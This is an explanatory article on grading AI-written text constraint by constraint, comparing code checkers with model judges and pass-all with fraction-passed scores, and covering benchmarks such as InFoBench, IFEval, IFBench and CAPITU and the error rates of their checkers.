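# Grading AI Outputs Constraint by Constraint: Code Checkers, Model Judges, and Pass-All and Fraction-Passed Scores

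## Constraints, verdicts and the two scores

Grading by constraint is a way of evaluating text written by a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The evaluator lists the separate requirements in a request, decides whether the response meets each one, and combines the results into a score, instead of giving the response one overall mark such as 7 out of 10. The list is called a rubric, a term borrowed from schoolteachers, who mark essays in much the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields a single verdict on the whole response, an analytic rubric yields a graded score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric, the kind used in grading by constraint, reduces every item to a yes-or-no proposition.

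A constraint is one requirement that a response either meets or doesn't, such as a word limit or a polite tone. A criterion is a constraint as written down for a grader to apply, and a rubric is the list of criteria for one task. A verdict is the grader's pass or fail for one constraint in one response. Usage varies. In *CoCA* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, the judge must answer "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT", while other judges must answer yes or no. Google Cloud's documentation uses "rubric" for a single criterion.

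### Why evaluators moved away from one overall mark

Until 2023, most evaluations of open-ended writing judged the response as a whole. A person or a strong language model rated its quality or picked the better of two responses. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *FollowBench* that ratings of helpfulness, relevance or depth overlook the constraints in the instruction. For example, if a user asks for ten books written in Chinese and gets a fluent, well-informed list of books in English, a rater judging general quality may still score it highly.

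An overall mark also doesn't show why it was given. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, called such scoring "opaque" for this reason. If a letter gets 4 out of 5, it may have lost the point for being too long, giving a wrong date or including a brusque sentence, and whoever has to improve the model needs to know which. Separate verdicts show which criterion the letter failed. They also let an evaluator check the graders one criterion at a time, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric*. If two graders keep disagreeing about one criterion, that criterion is unreliable, but the others may be fine.

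Human evaluation is also expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, according to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which confines its own benchmark to instructions that a program can check. Qin and colleagues reported that three experts needed 24 hours of work, worth $1,416, to grade the responses of five models to 50 instructions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered the yes-or-no questions about the same responses in an hour for $19.40, and its answers matched the experts' majority view 89% of the time. Splitting a request into questions saves time and money because each question is narrow enough for a machine to answer, not because people read any faster.

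Qin and colleagues tested whether the experts also graded more consistently with the narrower questions. Each expert first gave every response a mark from 1 to 5, then answered the yes-or-no questions about it. For each instruction and each pair of models, the researchers worked out which model each expert's grading favoured and measured how far the three experts agreed. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.28 for the overall marks and 0.53 for the separate questions. The gain is large, but the sample was only 50 instructions, and some of the gain may come from reading each response a second time, since every expert gave the overall mark first.

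*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with language models as the graders. Three judge models from different developers graded 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each response a single mark from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first. When the judges used a list of yes-or-no criteria instead, the number of matching ranks rose to 14, and it reached all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria as uninformative or unstable.

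The last step calls for some caution because the researchers chose which criteria to drop by looking at verdicts on the same 16 models. The rankings were also close to begin with, and judges that agree can still make the same mistake. But the rise from 7 to 14 came before any filtering, so that choice didn't affect it. Grading another model on the filtered list of 8,408 criteria costs about $2.10, which is less than before.

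### A letter to a tenant

Suppose that a letting agent asks a language model to write to a tenant, Ms Okafor, from a set of notes. The request carries five constraints:

1. The letter has 150 to 200 words.
2. It contains exactly three bullet points.
3. It gives the date "1 March" exactly once.
4. Its tone is polite.
5. It states no fact that is absent from the supplied notes.

The notes record that Ms Okafor reported trouble with her heating and that a firm called Harlow Heating will replace her boiler on 1 March. The engineer will arrive between 9 am and 11 am and work for about four hours, during which she will have no heating or hot water. She should clear the kitchen cupboard that holds the boiler and keep pets out of the kitchen. The office can bring its own key if she is out, lend her an electric heater, or change the date if she calls. The agent is Daniel Price of Mill Lane Lettings.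 The model returns this:

> Dear Ms Okafor,
>
> Thank you for telling us about the trouble with your heating. We have arranged for Harlow Heating to replace the boiler in your flat on 1 March. The engineer will arrive between 9 am and 11 am, and the work should take about four hours.
>
> Before the visit, we would be grateful if you could:
>
> - clear the kitchen cupboard that holds the boiler;
> - keep pets out of the kitchen while the engineer is working;
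> - let us know if you cannot be at home, so that we can bring our own key.
>
> You will have no heating or hot water during the work, and we are sorry for the inconvenience. We can lend you an electric heater for the day if you would like one. The new boiler is also more efficient than the old one, so your gas bills should fall.
>
> If the date does not suit you, please call the office and we will gladly find another.
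>
> Kind regards,
> Daniel Price
> Mill Lane Lettings

A short program can test the first three constraints by counting the words separated by spaces, the lines that begin with a bullet mark, and the occurrences of "1 March". This doesn't require understanding what the letter is about. Such constraints are code-checkable, and papers often call them "hard" or "verifiable".

Checking the other two requires understanding meaning. A program that searches for rude words would miss "As we have already explained to you", which contains none but is still curt. A simple program also can't tell that the sentence about gas bills goes beyond the notes, while the offer of a heater just puts them in different words. These are judgment constraints, which many papers call "soft" constraints. Papers usually divide hard constraints from soft ones as one would expect. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training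 models to follow instructions, lists "3 bullet points" and "exactly 100 words" among its examples of hard constraints and a specified emotional tone among the soft ones.

The two kinds of constraint correspond roughly to two kinds of grader. A code-based checker is a program that reads a response and returns pass or fail for one constraint. A model judge is a language model prompted to assess whether a response meets a constraint. For the fifth constraint here, the prompt would have to include both the letter and the agent's notes so that the judge could compare them. People can grade too, and evaluators commonly use a sample of human verdicts to check how reliable a model judge is.

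Marked by hand, the letter comes out as follows.

| Constraint | Kind | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 200 words | code-checkable | pass | 168 words, with the greeting and the signature |
| Exactly three bullet points | code-checkable | pass | three lines begin with a bullet mark |
| "1 March" exactly once | code-checkable | pass | the date appears only in the second sentence |
| Polite tone | judgment | pass | the letter thanks, apologises, and asks where it could have ordered |
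| No fact absent from the notes | judgment | fail | the notes contain nothing about efficiency or gas bills |

### From verdicts to scores

There are two common ways to turn these five verdicts into a number. The pass-all score is the share of responses in which the grader marked every constraint as met. Each response counts as 1 or 0, so this letter, with one failure, scores 0. The fraction-passed score is the share of constraints that the grader marked as met, which for this letter is four out of five, or 0.8. With many responses, an evaluator can compute this fraction over all the verdicts pooled together, or compute it for each response and take the average.

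The letter and the verdicts are the same in both cases, so the scores of 0 and 0.8 differ only because of the rule for combining the verdicts. Both scores are correct, because the letter does nearly everything the agent asked for but would also tell Ms Okafor, without any basis, to expect lower gas bills.

Both scores count verdicts, and verdicts can be wrong. A false pass is a verdict of pass on a constraint that the response violates. A judge that accepted the sentence about gas bills, perhaps because letters of this kind often contain one, would produce a false pass. So would a program that searched for the characters "1 March" in a letter that gave the date as 11 March, because "11 March" contains those characters. A false fail is a verdict of fail on a constraint that the response meets. A program that recognises only asterisks as bullet marks would produce a false fail on the letter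 above, where the bullets are hyphens. Many papers call the two errors false positives and false negatives.

### Where such grading is in use

Public benchmarks, the standard tests developers and buyers use to compare models, are the most visible use. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 models 100 questions from working professionals, each about a long document such as a lease or an insurance policy. A model judge marks every criterion separately. The benchmark ranks models by the pass-all score and keeps the fraction-passed score for closer analysis. In July 2026 the best model met every criterion on 30.7% of the questions. A companion benchmark on spreadsheets, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), has 791 criteria across 70 tasks, and its leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reached 38.3%.

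Publishers use different names for the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists "All-pass" as the headline figure and "Mean Pass" as the secondary one for the testing firm's own version of the PDF benchmark. Benchmarks that rely on code alone have had more trouble separating the leading models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, an instruction-following test with rule-based grading, from its main index because the leading models' scores were no longer far enough apart.

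Companies use the same method to test their own products before release. Google Cloud sells an evaluation service that writes a new list of pass-or-fail criteria for each prompt. Google compares these criteria to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of software. In an example from the documentation, the prompt asks for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article on renewable energy. The sample response is a summary and has four sentences, but it fails the optimism criterion because it ends on problems with the electricity grid. The service reports a pass rate of 66.7%, which is a fraction-passed score. The pass-all score would be 0.

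Product tests often use both kinds of grader in a single task. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a customer-service system has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks the records to see whether the refund went through, and a model judge decides whether the system showed empathy. The guide lets developers choose whether the system must pass every grader or reach a threshold on a weighted total.

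The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Verdicts on constraints can determine the reward. *VerIF* (2025) and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) both use code to check hard constraints, such as length and keywords, and a model judge to check soft ones, such as style.

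## Breaking a request into constraints that can be graded one at a time

A grader can only mark the criteria it receives. If the list for the tenant letter left out the word limit, a 400-word letter could get full marks even from a grader that made no mistakes. Someone has to turn the request into a good list before grading starts, because later steps can't correct a bad one.

### From an instruction to a list of questions

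InFoBench, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions about them. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, with rules about who writes them and how they begin, and then a short summary. The benchmark turns it into eight questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
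3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Does the summary have two sentences?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

A near miss counts as a no, so a single review of two sentences fails the third question. One subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and another checked them, until both agreed that the instruction sounded natural and that each question was clear and covered one thing. About half the instructions are simple, based on earlier research, and have an average of 2.7 questions each. The team wrote the rest to be harder, and these average 6.3 questions each.

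He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, extended this approach to longer conversations. Meta's benchmark has 1,645 prompts, and experts wrote up to 20 criteria for each. The average is 7.44 criteria for requests in a single message, 6.08 for conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 9.81 where the model must also obey a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The same person wrote each prompt and its criteria, which reduces the risk of criteria that don't match what the user wanted, and other people then reviewed them.

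AdvancedIF uses the pass-all score. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best average in the 2025 tests, meeting every criterion on 86.9% of the single-message requests, 73.9% of the longer conversations and 72.8% of the prompts with standing instructions. GPT-5 would do better on ordinary requests, because the writers kept only prompts that a model had already failed.

Most of these criteria restate something the user wrote, but others cover requirements that are only implied. The annotators for *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had to include both kinds, so a request for a walking tour for elderly people also yields criteria about rest breaks and accessible routes. They worked from the instruction alone so that they couldn't fit the criteria to a response they liked.

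### Criteria from experts and criteria from models

Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now ask a language model to write the list of criteria. RubricBench measures how much accuracy this loses by having a judge model pick the response people preferred in each of 1,147 pairs. GPT-5.1 picked correctly 54.6% of the time when it wrote its own criteria first, and 82.9% of the time with human-written criteria. Across seven judge models, human-written criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

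Generating more lists didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed at about 57%, while using two human criteria drawn at random from each list raised it to 75.4%. The pairs are deliberately hard, and in many of them the worse response is longer or better formatted, so the gap on everyday requests may well be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated lists of criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. Those unmatched criteria may still be reasonable, because the annotators were told to list only essential conditions. Missing the human criteria is a more serious failure, since those are the conditions the annotators considered essential.

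In *Rubricon* (2026), adding and pruning criteria selectively worked better than simply making the list longer. Pooling five model-written drafts raised the average number of criteria from 20.6 to 103.2 and the correlation with human rubrics from 0.364 to 0.402, while the selective method reached 0.428 with only 32.3 criteria. In *RubricRAG* (2026), showing the model examples from similar tasks brought the wording of its criteria closer to that of human criteria, without a matching improvement in meaning. Chen and colleagues cite the further problem that the criteria a model writes are consistent with each other but differ from those of other models.

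Some model-written lists come much closer to the experts'. In *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can write software documentation, one model drafts the criteria and a model from a different family critiques them. They repeat this until the second model accepts the list or they reach a limit. On 21 items, the resulting lists covered 89% of the criteria that the software's maintainers had written independently, with important criteria weighted more heavily. The sample is small and covers only one field, but the result suggests that the weak results in RubricBench partly reflect simple methods of generating criteria.

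Experts also make mistakes. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in 3 of 45 expert rubrics for financial questions. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 candidate criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges or splits, about one for every eight criteria.

### What goes wrong in a criterion

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine types, based on experts' criticisms of 85 real rubrics, some from AdvancedIF. Four of these types, along with contradictions between constraints, matter most for pass-or-fail grading. Other researchers have studied contradictions separately.

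**Several requirements in one.** An example from Aich and colleagues gives ten points to a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". If the summary is accurate but dull, a strict grader fails it and a lenient one may pass it, and neither verdict shows what was wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which presents a method for checking the work of coding systems, prompts the model to split most criteria that contain the word "and". *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a more exact test, under which each new criterion must be able to fail while the others pass. By that test, the eighth question about the hotel reviews still combines two requirements, since a summary can capture the sentiment and miss the key points.

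Some criteria lack a standard to judge by. One of InFoBench's simpler instructions asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and the matching question is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues concede that people would struggle to agree on what "helpful" means. Even a clear criterion, such as "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, is of little use if the grader doesn't have the right totals to check against.

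Model-written criteria can require details that the task left open. In one RubricBench example, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to the format used by MongoDB, a database system. The model-written criteria required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned, so a correct program built with other libraries would fail.

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write grading criteria for 500 real problems in Python software. For each problem, the agent read the unrepaired code and wrote a list of typically about ten criteria. It was told to write criteria that any correct solution could meet. A judge model then applied each list to the repair that the software's developers had adopted, and only 11.8% of those repairs met every criterion.

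Some of the failures may be real shortcomings in the developers' work, and some may be errors by the judge, so the figure doesn't measure how many criteria were too narrow. But among submitted repairs that passed the tests, those that resembled the developers' version scored higher, as one would expect if some criteria favoured one way of writing the code. Whatever the causes, a pass-all score on these lists would reject nearly nine out of ten accepted solutions.

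A rubric can leave out something the user asked for. If a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line and the rubric covers only tone and grammar, a 600-word email with no subject line can get full marks. Implied requirements are easier to miss. One user in RubricBench asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria called for a response that asked for the rate, while the model-written criteria checked the arithmetic. Under the model-written criteria, a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked the user failed.

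If a requirement is missing from the list, the verdicts won't show it, and rereading the list may not reveal it either. Gerek and colleagues point out that measuring omissions would require experts to write down the requirements independently and compare lists.

Some requests contain constraints that contradict each other. An email in *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) combines a limit of three sentences with an acrostic on a five-letter word. Those two constraints would be compatible if the word had three letters. If the verdicts are right, every response to a contradictory request gets a pass-all score of 0 and a fraction-passed score below 1.

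The most useful response may be to ask the user which constraint to drop, but that reply would fail most criteria written for an email. Models also seldom ask. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was good at spotting contradictions when He and colleagues asked it to look for them, but it mentioned them in only 45% of its ordinary responses to requests with one or two conflicts. Vague wording makes some cases debatable. The researchers didn't count "150–200 words" and "brief" as a clear contradiction, because "brief" has no fixed limit.

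Language models are not yet reliable at finding these faults. Aich and colleagues damaged good rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) therefore used a model's warnings only to decide which criteria people should look at first. An expert then kept, reworded, split, merged or deleted each criterion, and most lists needed two or three rounds.

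### How splitting and merging change the score

Splitting a bundled criterion makes it easier to see which requirement failed, but it also changes the number of criteria, and the fraction-passed score depends on that number. The letter to Ms Okafor fails one constraint because its sentence on boiler efficiency and gas bills is unsupported. In the table below, the letter and the requirements stay the same, and only the way the list divides the requirements changes.

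| How the list divides the requirements | Criteria met | Fraction-passed | Pass-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five constraints, as in the request | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Word count, bullets and date each split into "at least" and "at most" | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Unsupported facts split into those about the boiler, those about the tenant's costs, and any others | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Word count, bullets and date merged into one | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
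| Tone and unsupported facts merged into one | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose a response meets *s* of *n* criteria, and one criterion is split into *k* parts. If the response met that criterion, its score becomes (*s* + *k* − 1)/(*n* + *k* − 1), which is higher than before unless the score was already 1. If the response failed it, the score becomes (*s* + *m*)/(*n* + *k* − 1), where *m* is the number of parts it meets, and this can be higher or lower than before. In the third row, the sentence about gas bills breaks two of the three new criteria, so one mistake counts as two failures.

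The pass-all score stays at 0 throughout. A response meets "polite and free of unsupported facts" exactly when it meets both halves, so splitting the criterion in two doesn't change the pass-all score. This holds only if the new criteria together mean the same as the old one. "Gives a phone number or an email address" can't be split in two, because a letter with only a phone number meets the original but fails one of the parts. "Polite" also isn't equivalent to "thanks the tenant" and "apologises", since a letter can be polite when there is nothing to apologise for. An evaluator who breaks up a vague criterion like this may require details that the task left open.

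Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how splitting criteria changes scores on medical benchmarks. They took criteria of the form "all of the following" or "at least one of the following", made each item a separate criterion with an equal share of the original points, and had the same model regrade the same responses. In HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained them, because responses now got credit for meeting only some of the items. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because a response that met one item no longer got all the points.

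The two effects partly cancelled out. When both kinds of criteria were split, the average scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same. On MentalHealthBench, where many more of the "at least one of" criteria deduct points, splitting raised most scores. Dixit and Hosseini recommend separate criteria, but they acknowledge that the physicians may have meant "at least one of" literally, in which case the split rubric gives the wrong grade.

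Rewriting the list can change a response's score even when the new list is meant to cover the same requirements. Gerek and colleagues had their agent write three lists for each of 100 coding tasks. The score of the same repair differed by about 0.11 on average from one list to another. Grading repeatedly with a single list produced about a quarter as much variation. If one response scores 0.8 on one list and another response scores 0.7 on a different list, the difference is therefore weak evidence that the first response is better.

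### Do the criteria matter more than the way they are combined?

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed and combined the verdicts in four ways, with different weights and with or without grouping the criteria into a hierarchy. They measured accuracy as how often the score favoured the response that people preferred. It ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge model and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. They conclude that effectiveness depends more on how the criteria are designed than on how the verdicts are combined.

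Their own attempt to improve the criteria supports this only weakly. On 750 pairs from RubricBench, checking that criteria were valid and choosing those that worked best on sample responses raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%, a gain about as small as the differences between the ways of combining criteria. The gap of 22 to 28 points between human-written and model-written criteria in RubricBench is better evidence. It comes from a different experiment, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an evaluator should get the criteria right before adjusting their weights.

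However, Qian and colleagues compared only different kinds of average and didn't test a pass-all score. They also measured which of two responses scored higher, which doesn't change if both scores shift by the same amount. Such a shift could matter to someone deciding whether a single letter is fit to send, because that decision depends on the score itself.

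## Code-based checkers: how they work and the mistakes they make

Once an evaluator has chosen the criteria, a program can check those that depend only on the form of the text. A code-based checker needs little compute and always returns the same verdict for the same response. Its mistakes are just as consistent, so a rule that misjudges one response will misjudge every response of that kind.

Most checkers work in five steps. They extract the text that the constraint applies to, normalise it so that trivial differences don't matter, count or match something, compare the result with the required value, and return pass or fail. For the word limit in the letter to Ms Okafor, the steps look like this:

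```
check_word_count(response):
    text   = the whole response                           # extract
    pieces = text split at spaces and line breaks
    words  = pieces that contain a letter or a digit      # normalise
    n      = number of words                              # count
    if n is between 150 and 200, return PASS              # compare
    otherwise return FAIL
```

The letter passes with 168 words. The normalising line is easy to forget, but it affects the total. Without it, the count would be 171, because the letter's bullet points start with a hyphen and a space, and splitting the text at spaces and line breaks counts each hyphen as a word. Both totals fall between 150 and 200, but if the upper limit were 170, leaving out the line would make the letter fail.

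For the date, the program looks for a pattern:

```
check_date(response):
    text = response with every run of spaces and line breaks
           replaced by a single space
    n    = occurrences of "1 March" in text that have
           no digit just before and no letter just after
    if n = 1, return PASS
    otherwise return FAIL
```

The condition about digits excludes 11, 21 and 31 March. The condition about letters excludes "1 Marchmont Road", which matters if the letting agent's office is there. The first step lets the checker find the date even when a line break separates "1" from "March". A letter that says "1st March" or "March 1" still fails, which is correct if the agent wanted the exact characters "1 March" but a false fail if the agent only wanted the date.

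### What counts as a word

People who ask for 200 words rarely define a word, so the programmer has to. If the model had written "9am" and "11am" without spaces, the letter to Ms Okafor would be two words shorter. Leaving the greeting and signature out of the count would lower it from 168 words to 158. A hyphenated term such as "well-known" is one word if the code splits only at spaces and two if it also splits at hyphens. "Around 200 words" is harder to check because the programmer also has to choose a tolerance.

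*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models follow instructions in Brazilian Portuguese, and code grades all 59 of its constraint types. The checkers remove punctuation before they count words, start a new sentence at each closing punctuation mark, and start a new paragraph at each blank line. Under the paragraph rule, the letter to Ms Okafor has seven paragraphs, because the greeting, the list and the signature each count as one. A reader would probably count four. A checker that splits sentences at every full stop makes a similar mistake, counting two sentences in "The heater costs £3.50 a day."

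These rules are reasonable, and a verdict based on one is wrong only when the rule differs from what the user meant. An evaluator can reduce that risk by stating the rule in the request.

### IFEval, with strict and loose checking

Zhou and colleagues took this approach in their benchmark, IFEval. A prompt that requires bullet points also shows the model which mark to use, and a prompt that requires a title asks for double angular brackets around it. The benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, in nine groups:

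| Group | Types of constraint |
|---|---|
| Keywords | include certain words; use a word a given number of times; avoid certain words; use a letter a given number of times |
| Language | write only in a given language |
| Length | number of words; of sentences; of paragraphs; of paragraphs, with a given first word in one of them |
| Content | add a postscript; include placeholders in square brackets |
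| Format | number of bullet points; a title; highlighted sections; numbered sections; a choice from given options; JSON, a data format |
| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Capitals | capitals only; lower case only; number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | finish with an exact phrase; put the response in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | no commas |

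The team wrote the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks such as writing an essay. They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. One example in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, is to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections.

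Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that many constraints chosen to suit code checkers are easy to measure but have little to do with real use. Their example is the instruction to write a certain number of words in capitals.

Strict checking runs the code on the response exactly as the model returned it. Zhou and colleagues found that this still produced false fails. In one of their examples, the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds the words after "P.S.", it usually does so in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks. The asterisks separate "P.S." from the rest, so a search for the exact text doesn't find it.

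Loose checking also tries lightly cleaned versions of the response. There are three kinds of cleaning:

1. Remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text.
2. Remove the first line, which may be a remark such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Remove the last line, which may be a remark such as "Hope it helps."

The checker tries every combination of these, including none of them, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Let strict(*r*, *c*) be 1 if response *r* passes constraint *c* and 0 if it fails, and let *T*₁(*r*) to *T*₈(*r*) be the eight versions of the response. Then

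loose(*r*, *c*) = max { strict(*T*₁(*r*), *c*), strict(*T*₂(*r*), *c*), …, strict(*T*₈(*r*), *c*) }

In other words, the constraint passes if any of the eight versions passes.

One of the eight versions is the unchanged response, so loose checking can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail. Some of those fails were correct. Suppose the letter to Ms Okafor had 205 words, five too many. Removing its first line, "Dear Ms Okafor,", would leave 202 words, and also removing its last line, "Mill Lane Lettings", would leave 199, so loose checking would return a false pass. If the last line is a whole paragraph, a response can exceed the limit by much more and still pass. The same error can occur with any constraint that forbids something. For example, a response whose only comma is in its first line passes a ban on commas. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues use loose checking alongside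 strict checking, not as a replacement for it.

Loose checking applies the formula to each constraint separately, so it can mark two constraints as met when no single version of the response meets both. Suppose a letter must begin with "Dear" and have at least 150 words, and the model returns "Sure, here is the letter:" followed by a letter of 147 words. The response needs the opening remark to reach 150 words, but it begins with "Dear" only after that remark is removed. Loose checking passes both constraints because it can use a different version of the response for each.

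How much loose checking raises a score depends on the model's habits. In 2023, it raised GPT-4's pass-all score on IFEval from 76.9% to 79.3%. On CAPITU, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 73.5% to 84.0%, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort stayed at 98.5%. Claude Haiku often put a heading above its text, even when the prompt specified the response's first word.

The choice between strict and loose checking can also change how models rank. Under strict checking, the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 scored 87.0% on CAPITU, one point more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under loose checking, Sabiazinho-4 still scored 87.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 93.0%. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether a person or a program will use the text. A person can ignore an unwanted heading, but the heading may break a program that expects a particular first word. Zhou and colleagues report both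 strict and loose results, each as a pass-all score and a fraction-passed score.

### IFBench and overfitting

By 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Such a score might mean that a model follows precise instructions well in general, or that it has become good at IFEval's 25 instruction types, which developers had been imitating in their training data.

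Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to tell the two apart. It has 58 new types of constraint, each with a Python checker. Some require copying parts of the prompt, and others set ratios, such as two statements for every question. The team added these constraints to unpublished prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. IFBench has 300 prompts and uses the same strict and loose checking as IFEval.

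Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Many models, including some very small ones, scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its specific constraints but not the general skill of following constraints.

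The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the team deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained copies of a model on the same types of constraint with different ranges of numbers. For instance, one copy was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Copies trained on numbers outside the test's range did consistently worse on IFEval than copies whose training included that range. If a model had learned to control the number of sentences in general, its score should have dropped less.

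Dong and colleagues found a similar weakness by writing nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change a number or the task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, passed 92.1% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions of only 71.0%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed ten times, so the researchers also gave the model each original prompt ten times. It passed all ten attempts for 85.6% of the prompts. The remaining difference of nearly 15 points comes from the changes to the prompts, though some variants may be harder than the original.

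Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench because it soon stopped separating the leading models. Developers can train on constraints like IFBench's, as they could with IFEval's, so a high score may reflect that training rather than a general ability to follow instructions. When the best models are a point or less apart, a few faulty checkers can determine which ranks first.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

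Bonás and colleagues checked 100 of CAPITU's verdicts by hand. They sampled 47 fails and 53 passes from six models, covering different categories and difficulty levels. One annotator judged whether each response met the constraint, without seeing the program's verdict. Eight of the 47 fails were wrong, and all 53 passes were correct.

Five of the eight errors came from a single checker. The prompts required only a bulleted list, but the code also required a minimum number of items. Two errors came from the Portuguese word "nos", which can mean "us" or "in the". The code treated it as a first-person pronoun, which the prompt had forbidden. The last came from an incomplete list of connecting words.

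Eight of the 47 fail verdicts were wrong, a rate of 17% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The paper gives the rate as 8% because it divides by all 100 verdicts in the sample. But nearly half of those are fails, which are much rarer in the benchmark itself. If a model passes 90% of its constraints, only 10% of its verdicts are fails, and if 17% of those are wrong, its fraction-passed score is about 1.7 points too low. Bonás and colleagues similarly estimate that fixing the errors would raise most models' pass-all scores by one or two points.

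The sample is too small to support treating CAPITU's scores as lower bounds, which Bonás and colleagues do because they found no false passes. If 5.5% of all passes were wrong, a random sample of 53 passes would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. For the model that passes 90% of its constraints, an error rate of 2% among the passes would add 1.8 points to its score and cancel out the false fails. The sample also contains fewer than two verdicts per constraint type, so the audit could easily have missed a faulty checker for a rare constraint.

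Dong and colleagues fixed errors in IFEval before running their tests. One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the code counted only the letters a to z. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the code checked for fewer than six. A third required exactly six asterisks but showed seven. Some prompts required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

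The list of revised prompts covers 49 of the 541 prompts. Most revisions are minor. In 29 cases, the prompt asked for capitals or lower case without saying that the response also had to be in English, which the code required. The six prompts with incompatible constraints matter more, because even a perfect model could get a pass-all score of at most 98.9% if every verdict were correct. For comparison, the best two models in the tests by Dong and colleagues were 0.3 points apart.

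More complicated checkers have more places for mistakes. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked AI systems to restore scientific software that no longer ran and to write engineering and business software from specifications, then graded the results with hidden programs. While building and auditing these graders, the researchers logged 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

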